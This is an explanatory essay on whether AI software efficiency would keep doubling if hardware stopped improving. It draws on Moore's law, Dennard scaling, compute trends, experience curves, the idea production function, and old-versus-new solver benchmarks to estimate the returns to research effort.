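# Technological doubling beyond Moore's law: whether software knowledge compounds, and what follows if hardware stalls

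## Moore's law and the other quantities that double

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny electrical switches that make up processors and memory. For some decades, each doubling also made computing faster and cheaper. People have since applied the name to almost anything in computing that grows exponentially.

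Progress in artificial intelligence depends on several quantities that double. One is the amount of calculation, or compute, that developers can afford, which they count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Another is the accumulated knowledge of algorithms, data and training methods that lets the same hardware do more. These quantities double at different speeds and for different reasons, so one could stop doubling while another continues. The effect of a hardware stall on AI therefore depends on how much of the progress comes from software, and whether software would keep improving without hardware gains.

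### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He argued that putting more components on one piece of silicon lowers the cost of each, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. Beyond a certain number, though, so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cheapest number was 50 components per chip in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970. He noted that this number had been doubling roughly every year, and extending the trend to 1975 gave 65,000. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew the trend line through only five data points, and Carver Mead later called it a law.

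In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then at Intel, separated the growth in chip complexity into its sources. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become some 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had increased density by another factor of about 32. Together these explained a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100. Moore credited the rest to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning better designs that wasted less of the surface. He thought this source was nearly exhausted, with at most another factor of four to come, because the newest memory chips had little empty space left. He therefore expected the doubling to slow to once every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version most people now quote.

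The factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, the factor of 32 is 5 and the factor of 100 is 6.6. They add up to 16, one for each year from 1959 to 1975. Without the cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain, or one about every 21 months, which is close to Moore's forecast. He could subtract one source of growth in this way because he assumed that losing it would not affect the other two.

### Four quantities under one name

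Transistor density is the quantity closest to Moore's own. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, a blog essay on the limits of miniaturisation, measures density by the smallest footprint a transistor can have, because generation names such as "5 nm" have become marketing labels. By that measure, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002 and a little more slowly until 2009. A new design, in which the transistor stands up from the surface like a fin, extended the trend for about a decade more. Density levels off markedly with the generation labelled "2 nm". A 2023 industry roadmap projects roughly one more doubling, around 2031, from stacking one transistor on another, and no further shrinking after that. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, likewise reports that industry sources expect density to double over ten years instead of two.

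Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose along with density until the mid-2000s. This increase followed from scaling rules that the engineer Robert Dennard set out in 1974. Under these rules, engineers shrink every length in a transistor by a factor of k and lower the voltage by the same factor. The transistor's capacitance (its capacity to hold charge) then also falls by a factor of k. The energy of one switching event depends on capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by a factor of k³. The smaller transistor also switches k times faster, so its power consumption, energy per switch times switches per second, falls by a factor of k². Because k² times as many transistors fit on the same area, the chip runs faster while the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

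This arrangement, known as Dennard scaling, failed because the voltage could not keep falling, as *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through even below the threshold. That leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the threshold, at a rate that depends on temperature and does not change as the device shrinks. The threshold therefore had to stay high, and so did the supply voltage, because a transistor switches slowly when its supply voltage is too close to the threshold. The insulating layer at the gate imposed a separate limit, because it leaks significantly once it is thinner than about seven atoms (The Shape of Code, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, 2026).

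With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls only by k. A new generation that halves the area of a transistor (k of about 1.4) and runs 1.4 times faster then produces twice the heat per square millimetre. Chips had no spare capacity for this extra heat, because designers had already been raising clock speeds faster than transistors improved. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that this had raised power density by a factor of 30. Clock speeds stopped rising in 2007, according to The Shape of Code. Transistor density kept growing for more than a decade afterwards, and designers could use the extra transistors to do more operations in parallel. AI benefits from this more than most software because its main operation, multiplying large tables of numbers, splits easily into parallel parts.

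The quantity that matters most to someone paying for a training run is hardware price-performance, the amount of calculation that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI models and hardware, measures it by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this ratio grew by 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The pace is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, on sale from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times more cost-effective, or 5.2 doublings in nine years.

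This measure uses the peak speeds in the chips' specifications, which real workloads may not reach. It also multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Any gain AI gets from using shorter numbers is therefore additional to the improvement measured here.

The total compute of the largest machines has grown much faster than any of the quantities above. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips per machine and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Only the growth in performance per chip resembles Moore's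 law, and only loosely. It exceeds the general trend for AI chips (1.28-fold a year for 32-bit calculations, 1.38-fold for 16-bit), probably because the largest machines use the best chips available. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year, and power demand doubled every year.

Soft Machines describes growth from buying more chips as linear, unlike the old process in which each generation of chips improved on the last by a constant fraction. This is partly right. Buying more chips gives exponential growth only while budgets also grow exponentially, and budgets can stop growing for reasons unrelated to physics.

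### The paths that feed AI capability

Better hardware and bigger budgets are only part of what makes a more capable AI system. At least eight kinds of improvement contribute:

- Chip density, through smaller or stacked transistors.
- Chip design and number formats. Processors for AI contain circuits specialised for multiplying tables of numbers, and training has moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit numbers. Soft Machines attributes much of the improvement in Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, to number formats and arithmetic and only a fraction to Moore's law. Such changes take time to spread: Epoch AI finds that new formats needed three to four years to reach wide use.
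- Cluster size, the number of chips that work together on one task.
- Spending, which pays for the clusters and for longer training runs.
- Training algorithms, such as the Transformer, the network design on which most language models rest.
- Data quality, since a model can learn more from a better selection of text for the same amount of calculation.
- Post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after its first training on large data. Teaching models to reason at length belongs here, and on some benchmarks the gain was as large as the gain from the Transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.
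- Efficiency of running models, so that one chip serves more users or lets a model work longer on a problem. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying compute had grown 2.6-fold.

The list contains some double counting. A company that buys a larger cluster has also spent more, so cluster size and spending cannot be separate multipliers in a calculation. The software categories also overlap, because a new post-training method often consists partly of new data. Most studies measure the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability, without trying to separate algorithms, data and training methods. This is software progress in the broad sense, and many of the studies call all of it "algorithmic progress".

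### Current growth in hardware and spending

A quantity that grows by a factor g each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute, the computation used to train a single frontier language model, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4-fold to 6-fold), which means it doubles every 5.2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives a growth rate of about 5-fold a year, with the largest runs now likely above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

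Spending explains most of the growth in training compute. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed 5-fold yearly growth in compute. The agreement is partly luck, because the price-performance series begins only in 2023, but larger budgets still account for about three of every four doublings and better chips for the other. A hardware stall could mean that chips stop improving or that budgets stop growing. Training compute would still double every 6.6 months in the first case, if budgets kept their pace, and about every 21 months in the second, if chips kept improving.

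The money comes largely from a handful of companies, though not all of their capital expenditure goes to AI. Capital expenditure by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023 and came close to half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. In February 2026, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* reported that all of these companies except Oracle planned to spend a combined $650 billion or so that year, compared with $359 billion in 2025 and $31 billion a decade earlier.

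| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Capital expenditure of five large companies, since 2023 | 1.7× | 16 months | Epoch AI |
| Chips in the largest AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 18 months | Pilz and colleagues |
| Performance of the largest AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 9 months | Pilz and colleagues |
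| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5× | 6.6 months | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |

By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the supercomputer trend. The largest in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Worldwide, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about 6-fold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull between chip generations.

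Training compute cannot grow faster than the world's supply of chips forever. It has so far because developers have trained for longer and taken a larger share of the chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will keep gaining share through 2026. Within a few years they may have little share left to gain, and their compute could then grow only about as fast as total chip production. Production itself could speed up, but capital expenditure on AI is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

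### Effective compute

To combine hardware and software in one number, researchers multiply them. Effective compute E is the training compute C times an efficiency factor A, which measures how much software has improved since some base year:

E = C × A

If today's software needs a tenth of the compute that base-year software needed to reach the same performance, then A is 10, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP counts as 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of effective compute. Taking base-2 logarithms of the product gives log₂ E = log₂ C + log₂ A. Each logarithm counts doublings, so the doublings per year of C and A add up to those of E. In terms of doubling times T, 1/T<sub>E</sub> = 1/T<sub>C</sub> + 1/T<sub>A</sub>.

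As an example in round numbers, if hardware doubles every 24 months and software every 12, effective compute doubles 1.5 times a year, or once every 8 months. Over four years, hardware contributes a factor of 4 and software a factor of 16, so effective compute grows 64-fold. If hardware then stopped improving, and software progress were independent of it, effective compute would still double every 12 months and grow 16-fold in four years. Progress would slow by a third, from 1.5 doublings a year to 1.

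Estimates for real AI systems use the same arithmetic with larger numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies a 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute by a 3-fold yearly gain in training efficiency, which gives more than 10-fold. It then multiplies by a further 3 for post-training improvements, based on an informal estimate by the AI developer Anthropic, for a total of more than 30-fold a year. On these figures, if compute stopped growing, software would still improve 9-fold a year, doubling in under four months. This result depends heavily on the unstated assumption that software gains would continue at the same rate without growth in compute.

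This assumes that software efficiency, A, would have grown just as fast if compute, C, had not grown. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses f(C) for the saving from a new training method, meaning that a developer using the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method achieved with C. If f is the same at every scale, a hardware stall leaves the saving intact. But f may rise with C. Suppose, for illustration, that a method saves a factor of 2 at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and a factor of 8 at 10<sup>25</sup>. As developers move from the smaller scale to the larger, a comparison of frontier models will show software efficiency improving another fourfold, although nobody has invented anything new. Gains of this kind stop when compute stops growing.

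With the same round numbers, if half of the yearly doubling in software depended on scale in this way, a hardware stall would leave half a doubling a year, and effective compute would double every 24 months instead of every 12. A stall may also slow the discovery of new ideas, because researchers test ideas by training models and a fixed stock of chips limits how many they can test. However, AI systems that take over part of the research could speed up discovery on existing chips. The 12-month figure could therefore be too short or too long, and evidence is needed on whether software progress is independent of growing hardware.

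## Theory: why knowledge can compound, and when it stops

Whether software would keep improving without better hardware depends on why it improves exponentially. Economists and forecasters have studied the same question for aeroplanes, chemicals, solar panels and whole economies, in some cases since the 1930s. They have found several reasons why knowledge builds on itself and have a simple model of what must keep growing for this to continue.

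### How knowledge builds on itself

An improvement to software usually cuts the work by a fraction, not a fixed amount. If one training method halves the compute needed for a given result and an unrelated method halves it again, a developer who uses both needs a quarter of the compute. Ten such methods cut it to about a thousandth. If researchers keep finding equally good ideas at a steady rate, efficiency therefore grows exponentially. Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the example of better training algorithms, whose gains multiply with those from post-training and quantisation (storing a finished model's numbers with fewer digits so that it runs faster).

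The gains from successive improvements multiply only while each improvement removes a different kind of waste. Moore expected clever chip design to contribute little more after 1975 because most of the waste was already gone.

Any number of companies can also use the same training method at once, and the method does not wear out, whereas a chip can work on only one company's training run at a time. Economists call ideas like this non-rival, and Paul Romer based a theory of growth on them in 1990. Once somebody has paid for a discovery, copying it costs almost nothing, and the total saving grows with the number of users. In AI this holds fully only for published methods, because companies keep some methods secret and their competitors then spend effort rediscovering them.

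New ideas often combine old ones. The economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model on this observation in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). Ten ideas can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of ideas. If a fixed share of all pairs proved useful and researchers could try every one, knowledge would grow faster than exponentially. But somebody has to develop each candidate into something that works, and Weitzman concluded that the capacity to do this eventually limits growth, because possible ideas multiply faster than people can develop them. In AI, trying out a combination often means training a model with it, which takes researchers' time as well as compute.

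A single line of technology usually improves along an S-shaped curve. Progress starts slowly, speeds up as engineers learn what works, and levels off as they run out of improvements to make. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), argued that successive S-curves together form an exponential. In his history of computing, electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, each taking over as its predecessor reached its limits. Kressel similarly writes that established lines of innovation in electronics reach diminishing returns, and that unexpected innovations elsewhere can then raise the rate of progress again.

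The chess program Stockfish went through such a change. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tracked how the computation it needed to reach a given playing strength fell over the years. They found many small gains and one large jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers began using a small neural network to judge positions.

Kurzweil's argument has a gap, because nothing guarantees that a new approach will follow the current one. If each new approach eventually yields a tenfold gain and one arrives every three years, the average doubling time is about 11 months. If one arrives every six years, it is about 22 months, and if none arrives, growth ends. A list of past successions also leaves out trends that ended without a successor, such as the growth of clock speed. Software has such cases too. Forethought cites an analysis of algorithms over several decades, most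 of them unrelated to AI. On problems with very large datasets, close to half of the families of algorithms had hardly improved, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency at least once a year.

### Wright's law and Sahal's derivation

Kurzweil treated progress as a function of time. An older law ties it to activity. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of building an aeroplane falls as workers gain experience and get better tools. He considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, and left new designs aside. Later researchers extended his finding to many products. In its general form, Wright's law holds that the cost of one unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

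C = C<sub>1</sub> × X<sup>−w</sup>

Here C is the cost of a unit, X is cumulative production, C<sub>1</sub> is the cost of the first unit and w measures how fast producers learn. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−w</sup>. If each doubling lowers the cost by 20%, w is 0.32.

In 1979 Devendra Sahal noticed that when production grows exponentially, cost falls by a constant percentage every year, which is the pattern of Moore's law. If cumulative production X grows at a constant rate g, so that X is proportional to e<sup>gt</sup>, then cost C is proportional to e<sup>−wgt</sup>. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost halves about every 6.2 years. Someone who knew only prices and dates would see a steady trend but could not tell that production was behind it.

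The two laws give different forecasts once production stops growing. A factory that makes the same number of units every year takes twice as long for each doubling of its cumulative output as for the one before. Its costs therefore fall more and more slowly under Wright's law, while under Moore's law they keep falling at the same rate. This means a forecast from Wright's law needs an assumption about future production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of space launch, projects that the cost of bringing a kilogram to orbit will fall from roughly $3,800 today to $300 in 2040 if the payload sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year.

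Such forecasts also assume that experience causes the fall in costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives several reasons to doubt this. Falling costs may instead cause production to grow, because lower prices attract buyers. Companies that expect to sell more also have a reason to spend more on research, and that research, rather than experience, may lower costs. Some technologies have improved considerably with little production. In one study that measured experience by the number of patents each year, costs fell exponentially even in fields where patenting had not grown exponentially.

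### Tests on past technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for predicting costs on 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals. The formulas included Wright's law, a general form of Moore's law in which cost changes by a constant percentage each year, and a rule under which cost depends on the current year's production, as it would if economies of scale were the only cause. Each technology had between 10 and 39 years of cost and production data. For every possible starting year, they fitted each formula to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

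Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law came close. The rule about economies of scale did worse at short range, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as current production. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. For the remaining formulas, the square root of the logarithmic forecast error grew steadily the further ahead they forecast, typically by 2.5% a year. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

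Nagy and colleagues also explained that the two leading laws performed so similarly because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. They used Sahal's derivation to calculate each technology's w from its cost and production trends, and the results closely matched the values they had measured directly.

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond, two members of the same research circle, tested how reliably trends over time predict future costs. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random shock, and that the effects of the shocks accumulate. Using six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

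In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error of a forecast made τ years ahead from m yearly changes is proportional to

τ + τ<sup>2</sup>/m

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second, which is the larger of the two at long range, comes from uncertainty about the trend itself. With m = 5, the expression equals 1.2 for one year ahead and 30 for ten years, so the typical error, which is proportional to the square root, is five times as large. Using 20 yearly changes instead of five would halve the ten-year value to 15. The observed squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts, but they grew in the same pattern. The predictions matched the observed errors once the model allowed for good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones.

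Costs had fallen by about 39% a year for transistors, about 10% for solar panels, 4% to 10% for many chemicals and 2% for milk. The technologies that improved fastest also improved most erratically. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few technologies had enough data to test this.

These results support extrapolation over roughly a decade, with wide margins of error, for a technology that is already improving. They cannot show that a technology will start to improve, because Farmer and Lafond removed technologies that had not improved from their data. Their examples of such technologies include coal, whose inflation-adjusted price has fluctuated for 150 years without a trend, and American nuclear power, which became two to three times as expensive while the price of solar panels fell by a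 factor of about 2,300.

The tests also don't show what happens when the activity behind a technology stops growing. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their data. When time and effort increase together, either one predicts costs. A model has to separate the two to predict what would happen to AI software after a hardware stall.

### The idea production function

Growth economists use an equation that does so. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies, and others have since applied it to single technologies. With A as the efficiency of software and I as research effort, for example the number of researchers at work, it reads:

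growth rate of A = c × I<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

The constant c sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers can work in parallel. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.4 times as fast if it is 0.5, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how past progress affects future progress. If β is above 0, each further 1% improvement takes more work because researchers find the easy ideas first. When λ is 1, doubling A multiplies the effort needed for the same percentage improvement by 2<sup>β</sup>.

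Several older theories are special cases. With λ and β both at 0, the growth rate is constant however much research is done, as in the version of Moore's law where progress depends only on time. Romer's model corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth forever, and more researchers produce faster growth. But in the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially and economic growth did not speed up. A β above zero accounts for this.

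The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, determines most of what follows. Suppose that A grows exponentially. Its growth rate is then constant, so the right side of the equation must be constant too, and I<sup>λ</sup> has to rise exactly as fast as A<sup>β</sup>. In growth rates, λ × g<sub>I</sub> = β × g<sub>A</sub>, or

g<sub>A</sub> = r × g<sub>I</sub>

Exponential progress therefore requires exponentially growing effort whenever λ and β are above zero, though a higher r lets that effort grow more slowly. If r is 1.4, software that doubles every 12 months requires research effort that doubles about every 17 months.

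If effort stays constant instead, integrating the equation over t years gives

A<sup>β</sup> = A<sub>0</sub><sup>β</sup> + β × c × I<sup>λ</sup> × t

where A<sub>0</sub> is the efficiency at the start. The quantity A<sup>β</sup> rises in a straight line, and each doubling of A takes 2<sup>β</sup> times as long as the one before. With β = 1, a first doubling in 12 months leads to a second in 24 and a third in 48. Progress never quite stops, but it is no longer exponential.

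If λ is 1, the same calculation gives a version of Wright's law, with cumulative research in place of cumulative production and r in place of w. A<sup>β</sup> then rises in proportion to all the research done so far, and once that total is large, each doubling of it produces r doublings of efficiency. Forethought defines r this way and cites experience curves as indirect evidence for the relationship, but warns that they concern practice in manufacturing more than deliberate research.

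### When software supplies the effort

Suppose that AI systems did all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. If the systems became twice as efficient to run, twice as many could work on the same chips, so research effort, I, would be proportional to A. Putting A in place of I in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. The growth rate therefore rises over time if λ is larger than β, which means that r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the last.

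The table shows five doublings for r = 0.7 and r = 1.5, assuming λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes a month. The case where r = 0.7 and AI systems do the research comes from Forethought. The other cases use the same formulas.

| Returns to research effort | Source of effort | Days for each of the first five doublings | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | constant number of researchers | 30, 82, 220, 593, 1,596 | 2,522 |
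| r = 0.7 | AI systems on fixed hardware | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 |
| r = 1.5 | constant number of researchers | 30, 48, 77, 122, 193 | 470 |
| r = 1.5 | AI systems on fixed hardware | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 | 101 |

With r = 0.7, progress by AI researchers slows, but software still becomes 32 times as efficient within ten months. Progress also slows with r = 1.5 if the research staff stays constant. It accelerates at that r only when better software produces more research.

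In the accelerating case, doublings shorten so quickly that the formula reaches infinity after about 147 days. No real process can do that, so r would have to fall at some point. Forethought argues that a fixed amount of hardware must have some maximum capability, and that r reaches zero there. Nobody knows how far away that maximum is, but Forethought thinks it is distant because humans are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth able to do science.

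The speed also depends on λ, which the table sets at its most favourable value. If λ were 0.5 and r still 1.5, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last instead of 79%. The process would still accelerate, but the formula would reach infinity after about nine months instead of five. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, which is evidence for a λ below 1.

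The threshold of 1 applies to software alone. Erdil and colleagues model a whole economy in which better technology raises output, and investing that output pays for more research. Growth in their model accelerates without limit when r plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1, so a lower r is enough. AI companies that could spend rising revenue on more chips would be in a similar position, but a hardware stall would prevent that.

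### How large r is

Sustaining Moore's law took a growing research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is 4.2 doublings of effort, and density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades or so. Dividing 20 by 4.2 gives an r of almost 5, although people often cite the 18-fold increase as evidence of a field in decline. Forethought cites similar estimates of r for the cost of computing, about 7 historically and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, but notes that they may be somewhat too high.

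Bloom and colleagues found a much lower r for the American economy as a whole. Assuming that λ is 1, they estimated β at 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the same data and obtained a similar r of about 0.25. They also tested whether research effort affected productivity at all, and could not rule out that it had no effect (p = 0.13).

The problem Sahal identified arises here too, because researchers and productivity both grew so steadily from 1948 to 2014 that their correlation was 0.974. For separating λ from β, the 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations. We can estimate the ratio r from two steady trends if effort drives progress, but we can't use those trends to confirm that it does. Erdil and colleagues add that critics have found Bloom's results sensitive to how one measures research, most of all for Moore's law.

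They also estimated r for five kinds of software. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under numerical limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The last column of the table shows the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, a shortcut that assumes both grow at steady rates.

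| Field | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and that estimate rests on the weakest figure. Erdil and colleagues got that figure, a two-year doubling for the software, by combining the traditional two-year doubling of Moore's law with another paper's statement that progress in algorithms had mattered at least as much as progress in hardware.

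The estimate for chess deserves the most weight on statistical grounds. It uses 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency and daily counts of the tests its developers ran on new versions. The number of tests varied enough over the years for its effect on progress to be detectable (p = 0.004). The resulting r is below 1, though not significantly. Simply dividing growth rates overstated r almost threefold, which is a reason to distrust other values that researchers have calculated this way, including those for hardware above.

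For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for progress over the whole period, and they measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. One observation cannot determine the equation's three unknowns, so they began with very broad assumptions, under which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5. The observation narrowed this range considerably, but they had no way to check whether the equation fits these fields. In every field, including chess, causation may also run the other way, because researchers move into areas that already look promising.

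Computer vision is the closest of the five to today's AI. Its software doubled in efficiency about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and its r of 1.44 would be high enough for self-sustaining growth. However, that figure is for efficiency in training models, and the number of AI researchers that can run on a given stock of chips depends on how efficiently models run. Forethought mentions a preliminary, unpublished Epoch AI estimate of r for language models that is at least as high.

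Forethought then raises its estimate, because post-training and new abilities add gains not counted in measures of training efficiency. It thinks each might increase r by up to a factor of two, which brings the range to 1 to 4. For a world with fixed hardware, it lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, mainly because compute for experiments would stop growing. These adjustments are guesses, and r could still be above or below 1.

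### What compounding means for software

Money in a savings account grows at a constant rate without further deposits. Software knowledge would compound in that sense only if β were zero. In Stockfish, the one software field with good data, β is 0.48 with a standard error of 0.07. Past gains remain and multiply, but each new one is harder to find, so growing at a constant rate takes more and more effort.

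The difference is large even over a few years. For example, suppose software is doubling every 12 months when hardware stalls, with an r of 1.4, close to the estimate for computer vision, and a λ of 1. If research effort keeps growing as before, software improves 16-fold in four years. If effort stays at its level when hardware stalled, software improves 4.6-fold, and its doubling time lengthens to three years by the end of that period. If AI systems did all the research from the start of the stall, the equation gives an improvement of about 240-fold.

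With the r of 0.83 from chess, constant research effort yields a 3.4-fold improvement and AI researchers yield a 9-fold improvement, so even a fully automated research staff would fall short of the old trend. What happens after a hardware stall therefore depends at least as much on research effort as on the current speed of software progress.

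## Experiments that run old and new software on the same machines

Programs and computers usually improve together, so when a calculation gets faster over twenty years, either could be responsible. Researchers have separated the two in a few fields (mathematical planning, logic and chess) by running old and new programs on old and new computers. They have to use statistical comparisons for today's AI models, but the experiments in the older fields are the most direct evidence of how fast software improves on unchanged hardware.

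A complete experiment has four runs, with the old and new programs each tested on the old and new computers. Suppose the old program takes 1,000 seconds on the old computer and 100 seconds on the new one, so hardware alone gives a speedup of 10 times. The new program takes 50 seconds on the old computer, so software alone gives a speedup of 20 times. If the two gains are independent, the new program should take 5 seconds on the new computer. If it takes 1 second, the combination gives a further speedup of 5 times that neither improvement would have produced alone.

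In that case, the size of the software gain depends on which computer runs the programs. The new program is 20 times faster than the old one on the old computer and 100 times faster on the new computer. Most studies compare programs only on a recent computer, so they would report the factor of 100, which includes the part of the gain that needed better hardware.

### Mathematical optimisation

The longest record comes from commercial optimisation programs, called solvers. In linear programming, the quantities in a plan, such as tonnes of oil, can take any value. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories to build, so the solver has to search through a huge number of combinations.

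Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, followed the solver CPLEX from its first release in 1988. For each linear test problem, he used the fastest of the program's three methods. By 2004, better algorithms had made CPLEX about 3,300 times faster, and better machines had made it about 1,600 times faster again, for a combined speedup of more than five million. Software speed had doubled about every 16 months and hardware speed about every 18.

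In the mid-1980s, specialists generally thought that the simplex method, the standard approach since 1947, had little room left to improve. But a different method that Narendra Karmarkar published in 1984 worked well in practice, and the interest it aroused led to better versions of the simplex method too. Bixby found essentially no further improvement in the standard algorithms between 2004 and 2012. Extrapolating the earlier 16-month doubling would have predicted a gain of more than 60-fold over those eight years.

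In 2007, Bixby ran a much larger test on mixed-integer programming. He ran twelve versions of CPLEX, the earliest from 1991, on 1,892 real-world problems, using identical computers and a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. He compared each version with its predecessor, averaged the speed-ups and multiplied the averages, which gave a total speed-up of more than 29,000 times. The largest single step, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the developers of CPLEX systematically added ideas from about thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had ignored. A newer solver, Gurobi, became another 16 times faster between 2009 and 2012. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimated speed-up of 780,000 times from 1991 to 2015, a doubling about every 15 months.

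Bixby was measuring products that he had helped to sell, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that, as chief executive of Gurobi, he had an incentive to show large gains. It also points out that the time limit made the gains look smaller. Early solvers hit the limit more often, and counting those runs as 30,000 seconds made them look faster than they were.

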